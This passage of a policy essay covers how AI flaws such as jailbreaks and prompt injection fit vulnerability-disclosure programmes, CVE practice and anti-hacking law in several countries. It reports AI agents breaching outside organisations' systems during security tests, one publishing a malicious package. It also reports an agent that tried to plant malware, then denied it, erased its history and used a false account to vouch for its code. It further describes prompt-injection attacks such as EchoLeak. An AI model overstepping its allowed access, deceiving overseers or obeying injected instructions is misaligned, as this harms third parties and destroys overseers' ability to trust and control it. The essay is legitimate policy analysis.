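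Similar attacks have worked before and since. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot vulnerability in which a phishing email also made Copilot collect information from an inbox, but the user then had to click a link. A researcher found it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a comparable flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. OpenAI received a report of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. The vendors could fix all three vulnerabilities, but the underlying weakness remained.

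Extraction also breaks confidentiality. Someone who sends a hosted model many queries can imitate its behaviour, recover some of its weights, or get it to repeat private text from its training data. NVIDIA regards this as normal operation of the model and recommends that applications limit queries and reveal less detail in their outputs. Lai and Spring suggest restricting access to a model as tightly as access to its training data. Few developers of public chatbots could follow that advice if their training data included anything private. A developer that has published its model's weights has no secret model left to protect, but it also cannot limit queries, so it can do little to stop a leak of training data.

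The main disagreement between the two views is over jailbreaks. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) compared vendors' policies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* and found that Google excludes jailbreaks from its rewards partly because a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session". That argument is reasonable when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but much weaker when the answer helps the user to hurt someone else, as in the poison example.

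The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability covers harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and also conditions that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". A ban on helping with weapons might be such a policy. But under the program's rules, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" method of detection or protection should not normally count, unless the method is "fundamentally ineffective" or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. If refusal training is an inherently imperfect method, most jailbreaks are not vulnerabilities. A jailbreak that works on almost any topic might still qualify, because it suggests that the safeguard barely works.

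Anthropic's *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024) announced rewards of up to 15,000 dollars for new universal jailbreaks that worked against safeguards the company had not yet released. A jailbreak counted as universal if it could get the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. This threshold gave finders a clear target, even though a jailbreak's breadth is a matter of degree.

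A false answer usually breaks no security property, because no attacker is involved. It may still be a flaw in the broad sense, like the dangerous painkiller dose, and Amazon's policy treats such errors as a matter of responsible use. But a false answer can be a vulnerability in some circumstances. For example, an attacker who plants false documents so that a company's assistant gives employees the wrong bank details has damaged the integrity of the company's information. One vendor in Piao and colleagues' study accepts reports about a model's output only when the output changes a victim's account or data.

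Whether a flaw breaks a security property is therefore a good test of whether it is a vulnerability. The test includes the model file, EchoLeak and extraction, excludes the ordinary false answer, and leaves only the broad jailbreak in doubt. The facts about learned behaviour matter more for deciding how much evidence a report needs and what kind of repair to expect. They don't rule out calling an unfixable flaw a vulnerability, and the CVE Program recommends assigning identifiers whether or not a fix is available.

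### What AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues examined how 264 AI vendors dealt with these questions. They took the companies from nine AI categories in product lists by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched bug bounty platforms, the web and each company's own site, and checked for a standard file that websites use for security contacts. They found 168 policies or contact notices. Two of the researchers independently classified a sample of 100 passages about AI and agreed closely, and one of them then classified the rest. They also used archived pages to trace changes in the policies since 2018.

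They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies, or 36 per cent. Another 40 per cent ran a bug bounty, 16 per cent had a disclosure programme without rewards, and 8 per cent offered only a contact address or similar. Only 48 companies, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI flaws, though about half of the model suppliers did.

The researchers then counted how often the policies listed each type of flaw as in scope (eligible for a report under the programme) or out of scope.

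| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Bypassing authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
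| False answers ("hallucination") | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are shares of the mentions, not of the 264 companies. Policies accepted prompt injection in ten of 14 mentions (71 per cent), so at most about 4 per cent of all the companies explicitly invited such reports. With so few mentions, one company could change some of the rates noticeably.

The pattern still supports judging an AI flaw by the security property it breaks. When policies described a flaw by the security goal it defeated, they accepted it in 29 of 32 cases (91 per cent). They were much less likely to accept flaws described by the content of the output. Model extraction is often accepted partly because the vendor is the victim, and Google's policy mentions the intellectual property in its models.

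In explaining their exclusions, eight vendors said that the flaws had too little demonstrable impact, seven said that the model was behaving as expected, and five cited poor reproducibility. OpenAI argued that model safety issues do not suit a bug bounty because "they are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Piao and colleagues compare the expectations placed on AI vendors with those placed on spell-checker makers. Nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter, but the comparison is of limited use for a product that generates text, because a spell-checker doesn't write the letter.

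The researchers sorted the companies into three groups:

- **Proactive (46 companies):** Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, actively encouraged reports about AI and explained what they wanted. Another 29, such as Apple and Amazon, added AI flaws to their existing programmes with little guidance. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, sent such reports to a separate channel without rewards.
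- **Silent (115):** These companies accepted security reports but had not updated their policies to cover AI. That doesn't mean they ignored AI flaws. Cursor's policy did not mention them, for example, but the company had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.
- **Restrictive (103):** This group combines the 96 companies that had no channel with seven that explicitly refused reports about AI.

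The last group's name is a little misleading because many of its members may simply be young companies that have not organised their security yet.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The incidents involved companies in their sample and occurred by the end of 2024. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26 per cent of the incidents and misinformation 15 per cent, but only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports about such content. The policies focused more on technical attacks such as model theft, which rarely appeared among the incidents.

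This mismatch is real but easy to overstate, because the database relies heavily on news reports and public submissions. It is more likely to include an offensive chatbot than a security flaw that a vendor fixes quietly. EchoLeak, for instance, apparently harmed no customers because Aim reported it before anyone exploited it. If a disclosure programme works, few incidents of the kind it covers should occur. The figures still show that many people affected by AI failures would have nowhere to report them if vulnerability programmes were the only channel.

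The counts also describe the policies as of August 2025, and vendors were changing them quickly. In November 2025 OpenAI (2025) published rules for assigning CVE identifiers to technical vulnerabilities that outsiders report in its products.

### How CVE, CWE and CVSS handle AI flaws

CVE catalogues individual vulnerabilities, MITRE's CWE list classifies the kinds of weakness that cause them, and CVSS rates their severity from 0 to 10. The CVE Program forbids the organisations that assign CVE numbers from refusing one solely because a product uses AI, so Palo Alto Networks goes too far in claiming that attacks on the way models process information fall outside CVE. The program's AI working group, which drafted guidance on model files and prompt injection, told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves.

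A CVE record is most useful when users can check whether they have the affected product. GCVE's *CWE 1427* includes a prompt injection in GitLab, a platform for managing code, that could expose the contents of a private issue. The record lists the affected versions, so an administrator can check the installed version and update it if necessary. A hosted model, however, may change without a public version number. The earlier CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) required a special tag on records that covered only hosted services. The tag shows why there is nothing to install, but a customer can't use it to determine which version of the model answered a question last month.

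The vendor of a hosted model can also repair a flaw without creating a record. The CVE Program discourages assigning numbers to vulnerabilities that nobody intends to make public. It recommends disclosure if a flaw could cause significant harm or if other people need to act, but the vendor usually decides first. If a finder publishes the flaw and the vendor refuses a number or does not reply within 72 hours, a higher authority in the programme must decide whether it is a vulnerability. OpenAI's policy covers flaws discovered outside its standard internal security processes, so the company's records may include little about flaws its own staff find.

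It is also unclear how to count vulnerabilities in AI systems. The CVE Program gives separate numbers to flaws that a vendor can fix independently. A thousand wordings of one jailbreak might be a single flaw, or several that need different training. Under the program's rules, an assigning organisation that is unsure should use one number. When products inherit a problem from a technology they rely on, each faulty product gets its own number if the technology can be used safely, and they all share one if it can't. Applying this rule to prompt injection raises the dispute over NVIDIA's database comparison again. Separate numbers for Copilot and GitLab make sense if their developers could have used a model safely.

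CWE has difficulty separating an attack from the weakness that lets it succeed. Prompt injection, for example, is an attack. The corresponding entry, CWE-1427, describes a product that builds its prompts so that the model cannot tell users' input from the developer's instructions. Under that wording, the weakness lies in the product's design, though the model's inability to tell the two apart is part of the cause. MITRE acknowledges that attacks and weaknesses in AI are still hard to distinguish. It is less concerned about the lack of a faulty line of code, because CWE already describes most weaknesses as insecure behaviour, whatever produced it.

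Another entry, CWE-1434, covers models whose settings produce an "unacceptably high rate" of errors, but it does not give a rate, so someone has to choose one. A yes-or-no test can be badly misleading. Suppose a jailbreak works in 2 per cent of independent attempts. A vendor's employee who tries it ten times has an 82 per cent chance of never succeeding and may close the report as impossible to reproduce. An attacker who tries it 200 times has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If retraining cuts the rate to 0.2 per cent, that attacker still has about a one-in-three chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. The vendor would need about 1,500 attempts with no successes to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 0.2 per cent.

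Finders and vendors could deal with this by reporting the number of attempts and successes, along with the model, the date and the settings. The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters. A 2 per cent success rate is alarming if attempts are free and unlimited, but less so if the developer suspends an account after three.

Severity is also difficult to score. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high), although both agreed that an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network without an account or any action by the user. A flaw in the underlying model would be harder to score than a flaw in a specific product, because the damage depends on what the model can reach. The same hidden instruction might do nothing in a chatbot without tools, leak an inbox through an email assistant, or make a payment through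 an agent with access to a bank account. The damage from ordinary software also depends on its permissions, but developers can connect one model to thousands of products that its maker has never seen. A useful score would have to include the assumed product and permissions.

### What depends on the label

Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability can determine whether its finder gets paid, though an ineligible flaw may take just as much work to report. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public prices for AI flaws. Twenty used the same scale as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

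The label may also affect legal protection, because vendors commonly put their safe harbor in the same policy that defines what outsiders may test. Among policies that mentioned AI flaws, 67 per cent included a safe harbor, compared with 18 per cent of the others. The policies that mentioned AI were more complete in general, so this difference doesn't show that mentioning AI leads a vendor to protect researchers. The safe harbor also may not cover a researcher who tests something the policy excludes.

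A vulnerability label alone rarely obliges a vendor to fix the flaw, and a CVE number doesn't. The label can, however, oblige the vendor to have a process for handling reports. Cattell and Ghosh note that the US Food and Drug Administration requires makers of medical devices to run coordinated disclosure programmes. Elsewhere, the obligation is usually a promise in the vendor's own policy. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 65 per cent committed the vendor to a timetable for responding to reports, compared with 31 per cent of the others.

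A public record of a vulnerability may matter most to people other than its finder. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts public CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain and attacks on models. Maugeri could not have sorted complaints that vendors received through private feedback forms in the same way. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller and its developer corrects the answer after a private complaint, other developers may never know to check their own models for the same mistake.

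## When security research is lawful

Suppose someone books an appointment on a clinic's website and suspects that changing one digit in the page's address would open another patient's record. They cannot confirm the flaw without opening someone else's record, which may be a crime in many countries, depending mainly on whether they had authorization and acted in good faith.

Authorization is permission to use a computer, or part of one, from somebody entitled to give it. A company can give it in a contract with professional testers or in a vulnerability disclosure policy, and anyone who puts up a public web page gives everyone permission to read it. A finder acts in good faith if they want the flaw fixed and take care not to hurt anyone while they look for it.

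Under older anti-hacking laws, whether access is a crime depends almost entirely on whether it was authorized. A thief and a researcher who open the same record without permission commit the same offence. The researcher's good intentions help only if a prosecutor drops the case or a judge reduces the sentence. Most recent reforms try to make good faith count earlier in the legal process.

### The US anti-hacking statute

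The main federal law against hacking in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It criminalizes obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorized access. For years, courts disagreed about whether people violated the law if they had permission to use a computer but broke the owner's rules for using it. If breaking any rule was enough, ordinary visitors who violated a website's terms of service could be committing a crime.

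The Supreme Court settled much of this dispute in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Van Buren, a Georgia police officer, had used his own valid login to look up a licence plate for money. As *Supreme Court Narrows Reach of Federal Computer-Fraud Law* explains, the court held 6–3 that he had not violated the CFAA, because his job gave him access to the database. *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*, published by Project DISCO, quotes Justice Barrett's description of the test as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry". People exceed their authorized access when they enter files, folders or databases that are closed to them, but not when they use information they were entitled to see for a bad purpose.

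The government argued that its charging policy would prevent absurd prosecutions, but this did not persuade the court. According to Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law*, the majority objected that guilt could depend on whether an employer worded a rule as a limit on "use" or on "access".

The court did not fully explain what closes a gate. A password presumably does, but the justices left open whether a written rule alone can. This makes the clinic's website a difficult case. Nothing stops a visitor from changing the address, yet the clinic obviously did not mean to let patients read each other's records. A researcher who opens a record this way could argue that the gate was up, but would be taking a risk.

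### The 2022 promise not to prosecute

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and use what they learn primarily to make that class of device or service, or its users, safer.

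Someone who opened one record on the clinic's website, stopped and told the clinic would have a good claim to this protection. The claim would be much weaker if they had downloaded ten thousand records to prove how serious the leak was, because copying private data puts patients at risk even if the person never publishes it. The department also gave the example of a person who finds vulnerabilities to extort the owners of the devices, which is not good faith even if the person calls it research.

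The policy also covers some conduct unrelated to security. Prosecutors should not charge someone merely for lying on a dating profile, creating fictional accounts on a housing website or breaking an access rule in a site's terms of service. This helps researchers who use invented applicants to test for discrimination. The department wants prosecutors to focus on people who had no permission to use a computer at all, or who knowingly entered a part they were barred from, such as other users' email.

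Before charging anyone under the CFAA, federal prosecutors must consult the Justice Department's computer crime specialists. If the specialists recommend against charges, the prosecutors must inform the Deputy Attorney General and in some cases get approval. These steps make a careless federal prosecution less likely, but the policy is still only the department's internal guidance for its prosecutors.

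The Justice Department's CFAA charging policy does not bind companies, which can sue under the CFAA themselves if they have suffered enough loss. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* concluded that the policy gives researchers no firm assurance against liability, because it does not affect civil claims.

The federal policy also does not bind the states, which have their own computer crime laws. In October 2021 a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* found that a Missouri government website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers in the code of its pages, which any browser can display. The newspaper told the state and held its story until officials had removed the pages. Governor Mike Parson called the reporter a hacker and threatened prosecution. A county prosecutor declined to bring charges in February 2022, but a federal policy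 would not have stopped a state prosecutor who wanted to bring them.

A later administration could also withdraw the policy without asking Congress, as the department did when it replaced its 2014 policy with this one overnight. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, so officials who take office in 2029 could decide whether to charge someone who tested a system in late 2026. A defendant could show those officials the old policy but normally couldn't make a court enforce it.

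### Copyright law and digital locks

A researcher can also break federal law by testing a device they own. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, generally bans people from getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress was mainly worried about the copying of films and music, but software is copyrighted too. Someone who breaks the encryption on their own car's software to look for a flaw may violate section 1201, even if they never give anyone a copy.

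The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201 for three years at a time, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One exemption covers good-faith security research on computer programs. The researcher must have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the owner or operator of the computer. The Justice Department took its definition of good faith almost unchanged from this exemption, which also requires that nobody use or keep the results in a way that helps copyright infringement. The exemption protects against a claim under section 1201 but not against one under the CFAA. It covers only getting past the lock, so it gives no general permission to distribute tools for doing so.

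In the rulemaking that ended in 2024, AI researchers asked for a similar exemption for "trustworthiness" research. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records that this industry group and academics including Shayne Longpre wanted the exemption to cover more than security and safety. The wider scope was important because the existing exemption may not cover someone who tests whether a model discriminates against job applicants, since that person may not be looking for a security flaw. The Justice Department and members of Congress also wrote in favour of protecting AI research.

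The Copyright Office refused the request in October 2024, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, acknowledged the importance of AI research but thought the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their platforms. An exemption from copyright law "would not ameliorate their concerns", as quoted in Levy's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*. For instance, a company can close a researcher's account without relying on section 1201. The Office also found too little evidence that section 1201 had deterred anyone from testing AI models, according to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*.

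The refusal came with a clarification that researchers had wanted. Harley Geiger, who had represented the Hacking Policy Council before the Copyright Office, and Tanvi Chopra described it for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The Office said that three common techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201:

- using prompt injection or jailbreak prompts to get past a model's guardrails
- opening a new account after a ban or suspension
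- getting around limits on how quickly a user can send requests

Geiger and Chopra thought a researcher threatened with a section 1201 lawsuit over these techniques could now cite the Office's view. This is useful because a researcher doesn't need an exemption from a rule that doesn't apply. But a court could still disagree with the Office, and the clarification doesn't cover other laws. Geiger and Chopra also warned that section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption for AI research for purposes other than security.

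The next rulemaking has begun. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives 24 August 2026 as the deadline for petitions. Four petitions sought renewal of the security-research exemption, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), disclose.io's weekly newsletter. On 28 October the Office announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which had drawn serious opposition. The security exemption will therefore probably continue until October 2030.

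The Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions, along with the disputed repair exemption, into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. Given the reasons for the 2024 refusal, the best evidence for an AI exemption would be a specific project that section 1201 prevented. For example, a researcher might have wanted to test an encrypted model inside a phone for racial bias and abandoned the work on a lawyer's advice. General complaints about account bans did not win an exemption in 2024 and are unlikely to now.

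### What other countries offer

A few European countries protect finders by statute, while others leave the decision to prosecutors or are still arguing over a bill.

| Country | Protection for a finder without an invitation | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Exemption in the cybercrime law | No aim of economic gain; respect for data-protection law; a prompt report |
| Belgium | Exemption in the 2024 network-security law | A first notice within 24 hours and a full one within 72; no publication without the national cybersecurity centre's consent |
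| Netherlands | Guidance from the prosecution service | A public interest; no more intrusion than necessary |
| Germany | A 2024 draft exemption that lapsed | Intent to report the flaw; access limited to what was necessary |
| United Kingdom | A proposed defence | Accredited British nationals only; scanning only; work stops when a flaw appears |

Portugal published its exemption on 4 December 2025 in a decree that also implements the European Union's network-security directive, NIS2. According to ECIJA's *New Cybersecurity Legal Framework comes into force in Portugal* (2026), the decree took effect on 3 April 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers* lists a ban on seeking economic advantage among the exemption's conditions. The decree lets professionals collect their usual pay, but a freelance researcher hoping for a reward might have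 trouble meeting this condition. A vendor that offers a bounty has usually authorised the test already, so the researcher may not need the exemption. Before the decree was published, the Portuguese lawyer Inês Antas de Barros warned in VdA's *Cybersecurity law* (2025) that courts should interpret the provision cautiously, so that a rule meant to make organisations safer doesn't make them less safe.

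Belgium's exemption applies even to research on organisations that have never invited anyone to test them. Its reporting deadlines are strict for a hobbyist who finds a flaw at the weekend, but they create a clear record of who reported what and when. The ban on publishing without official consent restricts researchers more, because the prospect of publication is often their only way to put pressure on a slow vendor.

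Under both the Dutch guidance and the US policy, prosecutors decide which cases to bring. Dutch prosecutors are expected to consider whether the finder served a public interest and could have done so less intrusively.

In Germany, a justice ministry draft law would have treated access as authorized if the person meant to find a flaw and report it to someone who could fix it. The draft lapsed after the governing coalition collapsed in November 2024. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised legal certainty for security researchers, along with measures against abuse. Latvia is also considering a safe harbor, and its defence ministry took comments on a draft until 28 August 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*.

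The British debate is the furthest from agreement. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime and contains no defence for research. In December 2025 the Security Minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence, a protection in law that a defendant can use in court. The CyberUp Campaign welcomed this as a breakthrough after years of lobbying (*Security Minister*, 2025). In May 2026 the government put reform in its legislative programme as part of a National Security Bill.

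People briefed on the plan then told The Record (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*) that the defence would cover only scanning, which means checking from outside which systems answer on the internet and how. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, so they could not check that it was real. They would also need accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which about 300 people hold, roughly 0.4 per cent of the industry's workforce.

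These details come from unnamed sources, and the Home Office said it was still refining the proposal. If the details are accurate, the defence would do little to help the person on the clinic's website. Owners routinely ask for proof before they act, and a finder who obeyed the rule could offer only a suspicion. Accreditation is also a poor test of conduct, since an accredited professional can copy a database and a student can report a flaw without copying anything. Jen Ellis, a policy adviser who works with the government, told The Record that tying protection to credentials would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

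Members of both houses have tried to speed up reform by amending a separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In February 2026 the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer proposed a clause that would have required ministers to review the need for a defence within a year, as TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the question was "simply how" to reform the Act, and MPs withdrew their amendments, according to the CyberUp Campaign. Peers from several parties proposed a similar amendment in the Lords, which would also require ministers to consider how other countries handle the problem. The committee had not reached it after two sittings in early September. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* later reported that the bill was at Report stage in the Lords, where members can propose amendments again.

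### Applying the rules to AI systems

A researcher who downloads a model's weights and tests them on their own computer is in the safest legal position. They can authorize their own use of the machine, and if the developer published the weights openly, there is no access control to bypass. The researcher may still have accepted a licence that limits what they can do with the model, so the developer could claim breach of contract. If the model came encrypted inside a phone or a car, the researcher would have to rely on the section 1201 exemption, which would cover a search for security flaws but probably not a test for bias.

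Testing a hosted chatbot involves a company's computer, but an account holder has permission to send it messages. A researcher who uses a jailbreak to get instructions for making a poison breaks the company's terms but doesn't enter any closed part of its system. Under *Van Buren* this looks like misuse of permitted access, though that isn't certain because the court left open a question about written rules. The Justice Department doesn't consider a breach of terms enough for charges, and the Copyright Office doesn't consider a jailbreak to be getting around a digital lock. If the researcher tricks the chatbot into revealing another customer's conversations, the case resembles the Justice Department's example of reading other users' email.

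Testing is riskier after a developer has banned the researcher. The Copyright Office said that opening a new account after a suspension does not violate section 1201, but the CFAA may still apply. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a US appeals court held that a company had acted without authorization when it kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook demanded in writing that it stop. The Copyright Office's view may therefore not protect a researcher whom a developer has clearly told to stay away.

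The legal question is more complicated when a test reaches strangers' systems. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many AI agents obey hidden instructions, and puts a harmless one on their own website telling any agent that reads the page to open a second page. The researcher never logs in to anyone else's computer, but the CFAA also covers someone who knowingly sends a command and intentionally causes damage without authorization, meaning harm to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Opening one extra page probably causes no such damage. An instruction to send back the names of the owner's files would be much harder to defend, because the researcher would be collecting information from a computer they had no permission to use.

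The good-faith conditions are also harder to meet when the agents belong to strangers. A researcher who tests their own agent can use dummy data and switch the agent off if something goes wrong. A researcher who tests strangers' agents does not know what each one can reach, cannot warn the owners and may be unable to undo the result. A test with volunteers' agents would cover fewer agents but avoid most of these problems.

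Good faith offers researchers almost no protection when they handle certain material. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess sexual images of children, with no general exception for research. A narrow defence covers someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. A researcher who suspects that an image generator can produce such material may therefore be unable to confirm it legally, however responsible their plan.

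David Thiel of Stanford University faced a version of this problem in 2023, when he searched for abuse images in LAION-5B, a public index of billions of pictures that developers had used to train image generators. He used automatic matching against known material, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed the results so that he did not have to view or keep the images. This method can find known images in training data, but it cannot test whether a model can make new ones. Researchers need advance permission for that. In November 2025, the UK government proposed allowing approved AI developers and child-protection charities to test models in this way. A licence makes sense here because possession is itself the harm that the law is meant to prevent.

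### When the agent leaves the test

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the production systems of three organisations during security tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests had been running with faulty configurations since as early as April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The tests involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python code, and it ran on 15 systems. Nine days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI disclosed an incident in its own security evaluations (Faegre Drinker, *AI Briefing*, 2026).

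Anthropic could authorize a model to attack its own test machines but not the systems of three other organizations, so that access was unauthorized whatever the purpose of the tests. Whether anyone committed a crime is less clear, because the CFAA punishes intentional access. An employee who believed that the model could reach only practice targets did not intend to enter another organization's network, and prosecutors cannot charge the model. The affected organizations might still sue for negligence, which does not require intent.

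The Justice Department's definition of good faith would be only a partial answer. It concerns how a researcher designed the work, so an accident doesn't automatically rule out protection. But testers who let a model trained to break into computers reach the open internet will struggle to argue that they designed the test to avoid harm. Each public incident weakens that argument, because later testers will know what can happen.

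Intent is also harder to infer from an agent's behaviour. *Policy Pulse* recounts that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, saw agents act against real targets without permission. One agent tried at length to get malware into a real open-source project, then denied it, erased the history and used a false account to vouch for its code. A prosecutor would ordinarily treat erased records and a false identity as signs of guilt, but here they would not show what the person running the test had wanted.

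Anthropic responded by pausing outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks. It added a filter that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, and it now requires outside testers of unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use a test environment that has no internet access by default. A court could reasonably expect independent researchers to take similar precautions with their agents, though a well-funded laboratory can afford them more easily than a student. The British proposal would apparently leave unclear whether research done with an agent is lawful, because it requires an accredited person to do the testing personally and does not address work by an agent.

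### Evidence of threats and fear

Some legal threats, such as the Missouri governor's, are well documented. A German case went beyond threats and ended in a conviction. In 2021 an IT contractor investigating a problem for a client found a readable password in software made by the company Modern Solution. He used it and discovered that it opened a database with information on about 700,000 online shoppers. He reported the flaw, the company complained to the police, and in January 2024 a court in Jülich fined him 3,000 euros. A higher court upheld the conviction that November. Someone who reports a serious leak can therefore end up with a criminal record, even in a country that the British industry regards as less restrictive than its own.

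Cases like these do not show how often researchers are threatened. A researcher who receives a lawyer's letter may keep quiet about it, and newspapers tend to report the most outrageous cases. Nobody has a reliable count of the researchers who have received threats or of those who haven't, so the rate is unknown.

The evidence of chilling, where fear keeps people from doing lawful and useful work, is weaker still. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, told Security Magazine that vendors have often used the DMCA against researchers and discouraged research, but he gave no figures. A 2020 survey by the CyberUp Campaign found that 80 per cent of British security professionals feared prosecution, according to Computer Weekly. But the campaign wants to change the law, and people who fear prosecution may do the work anyway. British industry bodies told The Record that some firms send sensitive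 research through countries with clearer laws. If so, part of the law's effect is to move research abroad, where it still protects people.

The Copyright Office had reason to ask for better evidence in 2024, but that evidence is hard to provide because a flaw that somebody decided not to look for leaves no record. Researchers could help by recording the projects they abandon and the legal advice they receive. Until they do, the fear of legal action is credible, but how much research it prevents is unknown.

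### Would intruders use the defence?

The British government worries that malicious people would use a broad defence by claiming to be researchers. The concern is sensible, because anyone the police catch inside a hospital's network can say they were about to report the flaw, and prosecutors may find that difficult to disprove.

A well-written defence would depend on conduct as well as purpose. Suppose police investigate two people who entered the clinic's website. One opened two records and wrote to the clinic within the hour, while the other copied 40,000 records and told nobody for three weeks. If the law limits how much data a finder may take and how long they may wait before reporting, the court can distinguish the two without determining what either intended. Legislators could also require defendants to prove that they met these conditions, since a genuine finder should have the emails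 and logs to do so.

Some difficult cases would remain, such as a person arrested ten minutes after getting into a system. A careful spy might also look at very little and send a polite report if discovered. But prosecutors already have to make these judgements under the US and Dutch policies. A statutory defence mainly moves the final decision to a court and lets researchers know the conditions beforehand. It can also outlast a change of government, and legislators can extend it to civil claims.

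Informal assurances are less useful. A researcher whose company helps the British police told The Record about entering a criminal's network during an investigation. A senior officer told the researcher not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. The officer may well have been right, but a company can hardly get insurance or instruct its staff on that basis.

There is little evidence on how often intruders would abuse a defence. British industry groups say that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have reported no trouble prosecuting criminals under their less restrictive rules. These groups have an interest in the answer, and several of those countries rely on prosecutors' discretion, which makes the comparison only partly relevant. Portugal's exemption is a closer test but has been in force for less than a year.

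The arguments for a defence based on conduct are stronger than those against it. Its conditions can exclude most intruders while placing little burden on genuine researchers, whereas current British law exposes both to the same charge. For research with AI agents, legislators should add conditions requiring the person in charge to confine the agent to listed targets, log its actions and promptly tell anyone whose system it enters by mistake.

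## What AI developers promise researchers who test their systems

Suppose a researcher suspects that a chatbot that refuses to explain in English how to make a poison will explain it in Zulu, and plans to test this with 500 questions in each language. Asking them is probably legally safe in the US. But the developer's misuse filter may suspend the researcher's account after the fortieth question, which would end the study without any legal action.

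### Terms, suspensions and refusals

Anyone who opens an account with a hosted model accepts terms of service, including a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other companies prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests. 404 Media's *It May Soon Be Legal to Jailbreak AI to Expose How It Works* quoted one such rule, under which users could not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Developers write these rules to stop criminals, but researchers also have to try to get past a safeguard to check whether it works.

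Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, an image-generation company, made the most suspensions. It repeatedly closed the account of Reid Southen, an artist investigating whether its images plagiarised existing work. It gave him no warning or explanation. Researchers who don't get refunds soon lose hundreds of dollars to such suspensions, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

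This evidence shows that suspensions happened, but it is too thin to show how often. Southen is one of the paper's authors, and much of the rest came from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. They withheld most details to keep the researchers anonymous, and they acknowledged missing people who were too worried to start such research. They also noted that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

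People who use a model to test other software may instead find that it refuses to help, because a request to confirm a flaw in a web server looks much like a request to attack it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates from the leading models. Since then, developers have done much more about these refusals than about suspensions.

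### Why a promise not to sue is not enough

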